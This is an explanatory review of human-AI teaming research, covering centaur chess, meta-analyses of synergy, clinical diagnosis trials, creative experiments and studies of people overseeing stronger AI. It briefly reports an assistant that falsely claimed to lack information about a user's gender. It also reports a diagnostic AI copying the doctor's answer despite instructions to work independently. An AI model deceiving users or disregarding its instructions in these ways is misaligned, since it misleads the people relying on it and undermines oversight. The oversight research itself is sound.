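By 2013, engines playing alone had come within 23 points of the freestyle finalists of five years earlier. Regan and colleagues took this to show that the teams' advantage had gone. But the comparison was between new engines and old teams, and a team in 2013 would have had the new engines too. A 2014 tournament offered a better test. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes 30 invited players who could use any tools and had 90 minutes each per game, plus 15 seconds a move. In a preliminary analysis, Regan and colleagues found no overall gain in quality of play over the engines of the day.

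People could still win games by other means. Alvin Alcala, who came second, knew that one opponent was an engine playing automatically and would therefore be predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* recounts how he prepared an opening for it and won. Exploiting a particular opponent in this way would hardly affect a measure of average move quality.

Popular accounts often date the end of the centaur, or human-computer team, on little evidence. Cowen's 2013 post reported that some members of a computer chess forum thought people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, though they still did with a day for each move. Cowen added that these claims needed more systematic testing. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* then presented the change as an established fact. *Gwern about centaurs*, by avturchin, passed on the writer Gwern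 Branwen's verdict that the centaur era "lasted barely a decade", but this is a recollection, not a measurement. Engine ratings don't settle the matter either. Stockfish's is now above 3500, while no person has passed 2882, but someone who would lose every game to an engine may still be able to correct it occasionally.

Later evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, described how engines based on neural networks changed the game. In one game before they arrived, a book and the engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a different rook move, whose benefits lay too far ahead for the engines to calculate, and won. He was still winning with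 prepared ideas of this kind in 2017. After the neural-network engines arrived, he took the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game of that final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a single pawn, and still only drew.

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reported that by 2025 about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments ended in draws. The final of that year's main engine championship had a draw rate of only 47 per cent (*Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025), but the two figures are not comparable because its organisers impose openings on the engines. A draw rate of 98 per cent means that people rarely change the result. It does not prove that they contribute nothing, since every player has similar help and no group of engines competes alone as a control. The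 evidence suggests that the human contribution to move quality had become hard to detect by 2014 in games played at 90 minutes each, but lasted until roughly 2020 in correspondence play.

### When is it worth overriding the engine?

A team with the same engine, hardware and time as its opponent can always play the engine's move. It can fall behind only if the person wrongly overrides the engine, wastes time or clicks on the wrong square (which has happened).

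Suppose that a correct override of the machine raises the team's expected score by 0.1 of a point and a wrong one lowers it by 0.3. If a is the share of overrides that are correct, overriding helps on average when 0.1 × a is greater than 0.3 × (1 − a), or when a is above 75 per cent. Horvitz derived the same kind of threshold for LookOut, where the machine decided whether to interrupt the person. If working out each override also uses time worth 0.02 of a point, the threshold rises to 0.32 / 0.4, or 80 per cent. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time then gains an average of 0.04 of a point per override, and someone who is right 70 per cent of the time loses 0.04.

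If the team has a better engine, its mistakes are smaller, and correcting one gains only 0.02. Even a person who is never wrong then only breaks even, because the gain just offsets the loss from the time used. With days to think, that loss is almost zero, and overriding the engine helps if the person is right more than 94 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people could go on helping in correspondence chess after they had stopped helping in faster games.

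A tie between a human-engine team and the engine alone is hard to interpret, because a person who simply approves every engine move will also tie. Synergy means that the team does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. The team's gain over the person alone is a separate measure, and in chess it has kept growing. A beginner who copies Stockfish's moves will beat the world champion. A trial that compared only players with and without engines would therefore make teamwork look very successful, even if the players added nothing to the engine's play.

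### Maia and Leela

Synergy depends on complementarity, meaning that the person and the machine err on different cases, so each could correct the other. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, looked for complementarity in simulated teams. Maia, a network trained on human games to play like people, stood in for a strong club player. Its partner, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. Neither looked ahead before moving. When they disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish from 500 opening positions.

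With partners of nearly equal strength, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points a game and Leela 0.35. The team's score depended on its manager:

- A second, stronger version of Stockfish, which judged the two moves on their merits, brought the team to 0.48. Letting this manager search much deeper raised the score only to 0.50, although at that depth it would have scored 0.94 playing by itself.
- A network that saw the board but not the proposed moves, and had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust, reached 0.54.
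- An "oracle" that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue reached 0.80.

The expert manager probably did poorly because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could favor strong moves that its partners were unable to follow up. Its poor performance gives some support to Kasparov's emphasis on process. So does an earlier comparison by Krakowski and colleagues, which found no link between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs. But the trained manager had learned some chess, such as which pieces were under attack, so Shoresh and Loewenstein doubt that someone who knew nothing about the game could manage a team well.

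They then paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. With the first of these, both realistic managers still achieved a little synergy. With the two strongest, neither did, but the oracle still achieved large gains. It mostly relied on the stronger partner and used the weaker one for a few very important decisions. So a much weaker player can still make useful contributions, even when the realistic managers can't identify when to rely on it.

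It is uncertain how far this carries over to people. Maia does not get tired, run short of time or argue for its move, and a real centaur can question an engine instead of just accepting or rejecting its advice. Leela without look-ahead is also far weaker than the engines that correspondence players use, so it left more mistakes to correct. The oracle's score shows that useful disagreements exist, but the oracle knew exactly how the opponent would reply.

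### Beyond the board

Engines improved so quickly partly because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, which let programs like Leela learn from games against themselves without anyone judging their play. Where other work has those features, a team's advantage over the machine alone is likely to be temporary too, and to disappear first where decisions are quick. It is much harder to predict from chess how long that advantage, which some writers call a cyborg period, will last in other work. A review of stroke trials has no final score, and an error such as relying on the wrong trial may take years to discover. That delay slows the machine's improvement, but it also makes it harder for a doctor to learn when she is right to override the machine.

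Chess also tests only part of what Licklider wanted people to do, because the rules set the goal. A player who wants to win can do so by copying every move from the computer. A doctor has to decide whether a treatment counts as a success if it saves lives but leaves more survivors severely disabled. If she copies the machine's answer, she gives up setting the goal as well as choosing how to reach it.

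## Do people working with AI outperform AI working alone?

In chess, human-AI teams kept increasing their lead over humans alone even after they stopped outperforming AI alone, and the same can happen in medicine, business and creative work. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge for legal or ethical reasons mainly needs to know how much better the doctor performs with AI than without it. A hospital deciding whether it needs the doctor's judgement also has to compare the team with AI alone.

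To combine experiments that use different scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size. A common one is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

g = J × (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation

J corrects for a slight tendency of small experiments to exaggerate differences. With 25 people in each group, J is 0.98, which is close enough to 1 to ignore here. Suppose that doctors reviewing stroke trials score 60 out of 100 without AI and 68 with it, that the AI alone scores 76, and that the standard deviation is 16. Doctors with AI score 8 points higher than doctors alone, so g = 8/16 = 0.5. They score 8 points lower than the AI alone, so g for that comparison is −0.5.

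### The average across hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. It is a meta-analysis (a statistical synthesis of earlier experiments) that AI agents conduct and update. The agents follow citations to find new papers, screen the abstracts, read the promising papers in full and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, they had screened 15,495 records and accepted 420 papers containing 1,955 effect sizes. The accepted papers are all peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

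People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53 (95% range 0.45 to 0.61). But they did worse than the better of person or AI alone, with an average g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen team would beat a randomly chosen unaided person about 65% of the time, but would beat the better of person or AI alone about 40% of the time.

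People who favour augmentation on safety grounds can treat the shortfall as a rough estimate of the performance lost by keeping a person involved. It covers only what the experimenters measured, such as accuracy, quality or speed. An experiment that scores diagnoses, for example, doesn't measure the benefit of having someone who can be held responsible for them.

The shortfall also rests on much less evidence than the gain (171 effect sizes in 54 experiments), because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Those who did may have chosen tasks on which they expected it to do well. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro observes that organisations also lack this comparison with AI alone and tend to overestimate the systems they already use. She suggests that they run randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

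### Which of the two is stronger

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had already found a similar pattern with mostly older AI, such as programs that classify images. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Hardly any papers appear in both analyses, so their agreement supports the pattern. The ranges around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown.

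In the 2024 analysis, teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of each from a set of experiments that used the same interface and participant pool. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. People alone identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy, and with the AI's help they reached 90 per cent. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with help, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time.

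In more than 95 per cent of these systems the person made the final choice, so nearly all of the teams were centaurs. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, as AI improves and outperforms people at more tasks, teams will gain more over people alone but lose their synergy, as happened in chess. In the 2026 analysis, the gain over people alone was larger where the AI was stronger than the human, which fits the first half of that prediction.

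The kind of task mattered too. In the 2024 analysis, teams did worse than the stronger party on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, which had open-ended answers, teams did better than the stronger party on average (g = +0.19). The doctor's choice to include or exclude a trial is a decision task, and writing her conclusions is a creation task. But only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the range around their average (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. The evidence that teams did better at creation than at decisions is stronger than the evidence that they outperformed the stronger party at creation.

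Dividing the work between people and AI looks promising. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues had more cases in 2026, and found that teams with some division of labour had larger gains over the human alone and also compared better with whichever of the human or AI did better alone. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because they examined many overlapping features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Such findings can be unstable. For example, explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024, but were associated with larger gains over the human alone in 2026.

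### How far to trust the averages

Results vary widely between experiments in both analyses. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 93 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular job. Eight outliers also account for part of the shortfall, which shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 without them but remains statistically significant. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the human alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

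The comparison with the stronger party is also slightly unfair to teams, because every measured score contains some luck and the higher of two scores tends to be the luckier one. This matters when the person and the AI are about equally good and the experiment is small, but it can't explain large gaps.

Because the agents accept only peer-reviewed papers, the results lag behind the technology. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the papers for the 2026 analysis, but none of the experiments described below tested a model newer than GPT-5.1. Newer models perform better alone, which would make synergy harder to achieve if the 2024 pattern holds. They may also be better at working with people, and the published experiments cannot yet show which effect is larger.

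The agents may have missed papers or misread them. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage as a sanity check. They also had an agent built on a different company's model repeat the work on random samples. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. That is reassuring about the numbers, but two models can make the same mistake in interpreting an experiment.

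### Doctors and diagnosis

Medicine offers some of the clearest comparisons of people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders, who did not know which doctors could use GPT-4, awarded points for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

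*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases and the scoring with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, criticised both lists of diagnoses and invited discussion. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

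*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

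| Test | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cases, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General cases, GPT-4 set up to collaborate | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

Goh and colleagues found no reliable gain even over the human alone. The difference was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range of −4 to 8. The result may not extend to other medical decisions. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked on five cases about how to manage a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to a later review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

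In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors working with the AI came much closer to the score of the AI alone. Since GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the earlier trial, the researchers credit the improvement to how they set up the collaboration. That is plausible, but part of the doctor-first group's gain could come from looking at each case twice, because the 75 per cent baseline consists of the answers that group gave before seeing the AI's analysis. The difference between the teams and the AI alone was not statistically significant, so the trial shows neither a clear loss from working together nor any synergy.

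The AI's answers also depended on whether it or the doctor went first. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the cases where the doctor went first, but in only 3 per cent of those where the AI did. The AI had apparently borrowed from the doctor's answer, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. This borrowing reduces complementarity, which makes the AI's second opinion less useful for catching errors.

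In the kidney trial, doctors with AI scored 20 points higher than doctors without help, but they clearly did worse than the AI alone. They lost far more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 178 responses, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but doctors corrected only 85 of them. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. Before seeing the suggestions, doctors in the AI group got only 25 per cent right, against 37 per cent in the other group, perhaps because they put less effort into an answer they could revise. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a safer measure of the gain than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

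In all three trials, "AI alone" means that a model read a case prepared by clinicians, who had already examined the patient, asked the questions, ordered the tests and left out most of what turned out not to matter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that the combination did not consistently beat AI alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

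Trials with real patients have so far compared clinicians using AI only with clinicians working alone, and the gains have been small. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model that checked their records during the consultation. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of those whose officer had the model and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, they estimated that the model led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

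A panel of experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts. They rated about 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The panel thought 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. The model might therefore have helped more if the officers had followed its advice more often, though failures were so rare that even a useful system could have prevented only a few.

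Expert reviewers judged that officers with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such ratings. Reviewers in that evaluation also preferred the plans that health workers wrote with a model's help, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the conditions found.

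### Business and creative work

Experiments in business rarely include an AI working alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without generative AI. The participants spent a day developing solutions to real product problems from their own units. Individuals with AI produced solutions as good as those of pairs without it. In a 2025 working paper on the experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimated that AI improved the quality of individuals' solutions by 0.37 standard deviations.

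AI also made people's proposals less dependent on their background. Without it, technical staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with it both groups produced a more balanced mix. The improvement came mainly from better ideas rather than from more accurate selection among them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues infer that human judgement is still valuable for selecting ideas, but this remains uncertain because they did not test whether the AI would have selected better by itself.

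In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) compared human-AI teams with pairs of people. They gave 2,234 participants 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared online workspace. Each participant worked with another person or with an agent running on GPT-4o, without being told which. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but it could not submit an advertisement.

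The human-AI teams made 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than the pairs of people, but about a quarter fewer per team, because each pair had two workers. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Their advertisements were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. An employer could use these results to decide whether to replace one member of a pair with AI. The results don't measure synergy or the gain over a human alone, because no person or AI agent in the experiment worked alone.

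In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) did include AI-only groups, and found clear synergy. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess received a score for how close it was in meaning. An exact match scored about 202, although players did not know the maximum. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round's player saw the best guess so far. Some games had only human players, and others had only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. In the mixed games, a random draw decided whether a human or Gemini played each round.

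The mixed groups' best guesses averaged 88 points over the rounds, compared with 65 for Gemini alone, and they also beat the all-human groups. Gemini stayed close to the best guess so far in 99 per cent of its rounds, even when that guess was poor, whereas people moved further away when the score was low. Gemini's own guesses improved considerably in the mixed groups, while people scored about as well as they did in all-human groups. So the mixed groups mainly helped the AI, because people led it out of unpromising areas.

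The advantage over people was mostly speed, since the all-human groups caught up by the last two rounds. The game also differs from augmentation because the players did not set the goal or make a final choice, and nobody told them that an AI might be playing. Finding one word, with an instant score after every guess, is also much easier to share than writing a report or designing a product.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the partner had to be human. Groups that combined Gemini with GPT-5.1 averaged 73 points, more than either model scored alone. Adding a second AI model therefore improved on Gemini's score by about a third as much as adding human partners did.

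## When can a person improve on a stronger machine?

A person can be less accurate than an AI system and still improve on it. She has to be right on some of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and someone has to recognise those cases. In the chess simulations, the oracle could recognise them, but the realistic managers mostly could not.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities that set the limit on what a team can gain. Opportunity is the share of cases on which the human is right and the AI is wrong. Risk is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right. If B is the share that both get right, then:

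Human's accuracy = B + opportunity

AI's accuracy = B + risk

Perfect chooser's accuracy = B + opportunity + risk

A perfect chooser picks a right answer whenever the human or the AI has one. Its accuracy exceeds the AI's by the opportunity (the share of cases where only the human is right) and the human's by the risk (the share where only the AI is right). It therefore beats the better of the two by the smaller of these shares.

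In Shi and colleagues' data, humans were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on 65.3 per cent. Both were right on 49.8 per cent. Only the human was right on another 12.7 per cent (the opportunity), and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent (the risk). A person who always chose the correct answer when either had it would therefore score 78.0 per cent, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone.

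The gain would be larger if people and Sonnet did not find the same items hard. If their errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 62.5 per cent of the 34.7 per cent of items that Sonnet got wrong, or 21.7 per cent of all items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had even more errors in common with Sonnet. Gemini was more accurate than people overall, but people corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

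### A test on AI oversight

Shi and colleagues studied whether people can help oversee AI systems that match or outperform them. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The "human" answer to each item was the most common answer among three people, so a single person would usually score below 62.5 per cent. The researchers also picked tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent. People would have less opportunity to improve on AI in work it already does well.

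Two kinds of assistance were tested. In one, Sonnet offered its three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 per cent with the three answers and 64.5 per cent with the smaller questions.

These averages hide a large loss in human accuracy on the items that the AI got wrong. Accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent when people saw Sonnet's three answers, and from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent when they saw Gemini's smaller questions. Gains of 7.3 and 11.5 points on the items that the AI got right made up for this, but they don't improve a team's score because the AI already had those answers. With Sonnet's help, the opportunity, meaning the share of items that the person got right and Sonnet got wrong,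 shrank from 12.7 to about 7 per cent. Even someone who always chose the better of the two answers would therefore have scored only about 72 per cent.

People often failed to recognise the right answer when they were shown it. In one conversation, an assistant answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked without help correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet listed both answers with reasons but rated "not deceptive" far more likely, and two of the three people who saw its list chose that answer. They could not see Sonnet's ranking, so its explanation may have persuaded them. Gemini's smaller questions left people little to work out for themselves. For a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions.

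The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. A difference in ability alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, since a weaker group should also have done worse on the items the AI got right. But the researchers tested each kind of assistance with only one model, so they can't separate the effects of the method and the model. Neither assistant could search the web, which probably contributed to a 26-point fall on fact-finding questions among people who saw Sonnet's answers.

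This looks like automation bias, but people also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 per cent of trials. People overrode it in 28 per cent of the trials where it was right and 39 per cent of those where it was wrong. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. Telling people to trust the AI more, or less, would therefore reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

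Shi and colleagues also had programs choose between the human and AI answers, usually by comparing how confident each side was. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two throughout. Some rules rarely chose the human answer, and one always chose Gemini's, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

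The main difficulty is that an AI can be consistently wrong. The researchers asked each model the same question five times and treated agreement among its answers as confidence. On unsafe instructions to the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right, so the program kept Sonnet's answer. A different method, which chose based on the question's content, found more of the human corrections but also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

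### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can also mislead someone who weighs it carefully. Suppose the doctor has read 12 trials of a stroke drug and estimated how much it reduces disability. An AI gives her an estimate that matches hers, also based on 12 trials. She may take this as independent confirmation, but if she has already read eight of the AI's trials, much of the agreement comes from the same evidence. Treating overlapping sources as independent is called correlation neglect.

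Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this mistake outweighs the benefit of the advice. They measure evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Let p be the precision of what was known beforehand, h that of the doctor's trials and a that of the AI's trials. Let s be the share of the AI's trials that she has already read. The expected squared errors are:

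Doctor alone: 1 / (p + h)

AI alone: 1 / (p + a)

Doctor with AI: 1 / T + 2sa / T², where T = p + h + a

If all the AI's trials were new to her, her error would be 1/T. The other term is the extra error from overlap, which arises because repeated trials add no information and because she counts them twice.

As a small example, suppose p and h are both 1, so each trial adds a precision of 1/12, and she has always read two-thirds of the AI's trials. The last column shows how she would do if she allowed for the overlap perfectly.

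| AI's trials (already read by her) | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, double-counting | Doctor with AI, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (4) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 12 (8) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 15 (10) | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

When the AI has had six trials, its advice makes the person's estimate slightly worse. After 12 trials, the AI is as accurate as the person, and together they are more accurate than either alone (synergy). After 15, the person still benefits from the advice, but the AI alone is more accurate than the two together.

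Two thresholds separate these outcomes. The advice helps her when a is greater than (p + h)(2s − 1), here more than eight trials. The AI alone beats the doctor with AI when 2sa(p + a) is greater than h(p + h + a), which here takes just over 13 trials. If she has read less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps her. If she has read more than three-quarters of it, synergy is impossible with these values of p and h. She should then work alone until the AI becomes more accurate than she is, and leave the estimate to the AI after that.

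Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins as AI improves, but they assume people do not get better at using it. In the last row of the table, a doctor who allowed for the overlap would still beat the AI. Training might help her do that, and so might an interface that showed which trials were new to her.

However, better use of the AI can't preserve her contribution indefinitely. In this example, once the AI has 18 trials, they include all 12 of hers, so even if she uses it ideally, she only matches the AI alone. To improve on the AI, she then needs information it lacks, such as what she has seen at the bedside.

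The model describes only one kind of mistake. It assumes the doctor knows how accurate the AI is and gives its estimate full weight, but people often discount good advice.

### Keeping the judgements separate

One remedy is to stop showing people the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this using more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving one person AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

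The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. When correct advice contradicted them, people adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advising one person, so it is a poor choice for anyone who mainly wants people to catch the AI's errors. It also needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of the gain may come simply from adding that person.

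Whether the procedure beats the AI alone depends on how good the people are. It is in effect a majority vote between two people and an AI. If their errors are independent and each person is right with probability q, Berger and colleagues' formula implies that the vote beats the AI as long as the AI's accuracy is below:

q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

If people are right 70 per cent of the time, the vote improves on the AI alone only when the AI is right less than 84 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the vote is right about 83 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, consulting people lowers accuracy to about 87 per cent. Shared errors would lower the 84 per cent limit further. In the data, where advised people did worse than the AI alone, the procedure narrowed the gap.

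### Dividing the work

People can also judge only the cases where the AI is least confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with the task of judging whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of them, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

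This worked because the fact-checker's confidence predicted its accuracy well. But Jain and colleagues picked the cut-off that did best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

They then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning made them more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right, and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent, a clear case of synergy with a stronger AI.

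Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, when people had improved at the task, the combination reached 90.3 per cent without any assistance. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

The approach did not carry over easily to other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. Choosing between people and GPT-5-mini by confidence only raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, a difference too small for their study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9 per cent of the items.

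Xu and colleagues also divided individual questions into parts and gave people the parts on which the AI was least confident. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 on fact-finding, did not change on detecting deception, and fell by 42 on graduate-level science. These figures come from only 122 questions, so the individual changes are very uncertain. Dividing a task involves deciding what matters in it, which plausibly explains the failure on deception. When a conversation was about gardening, the AI divided it into questions about gardening and included none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

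### Making people think, and letting them learn

Some designs try to interrupt automatic agreement by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or consider why its suggestion might be wrong. Designers call these cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" do a similar job. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that these functions can reduce over-reliance, but that the most effective ones also tend to annoy people.

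Another review, in *AI Watchdog* (2026), reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. But three forcing functions failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those less inclined towards effortful thinking.

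Reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily improve decisions. The kidney specialists, who had to answer before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, were rarely misled by it but often ignored it when it was right. Committing to an answer first may protect a person's good judgements but also make bad ones harder to give up.

Feedback addresses the problem more directly, because people who are told which answers were right can learn when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given participants such feedback. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, so it mostly measured how people work with an unfamiliar system.

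The effect size for synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This suggests that explanations help once people can check them against results. But the 0.30 figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

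*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In one experiment, people who learned the right answer after each round needed only a few rounds to match their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. Amin and colleagues' forecast of automation leaves out this kind of improvement. Outside the laboratory, however, feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late or be hard to interpret, and by then people may be using a different model.

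## How do researchers think with base language models?

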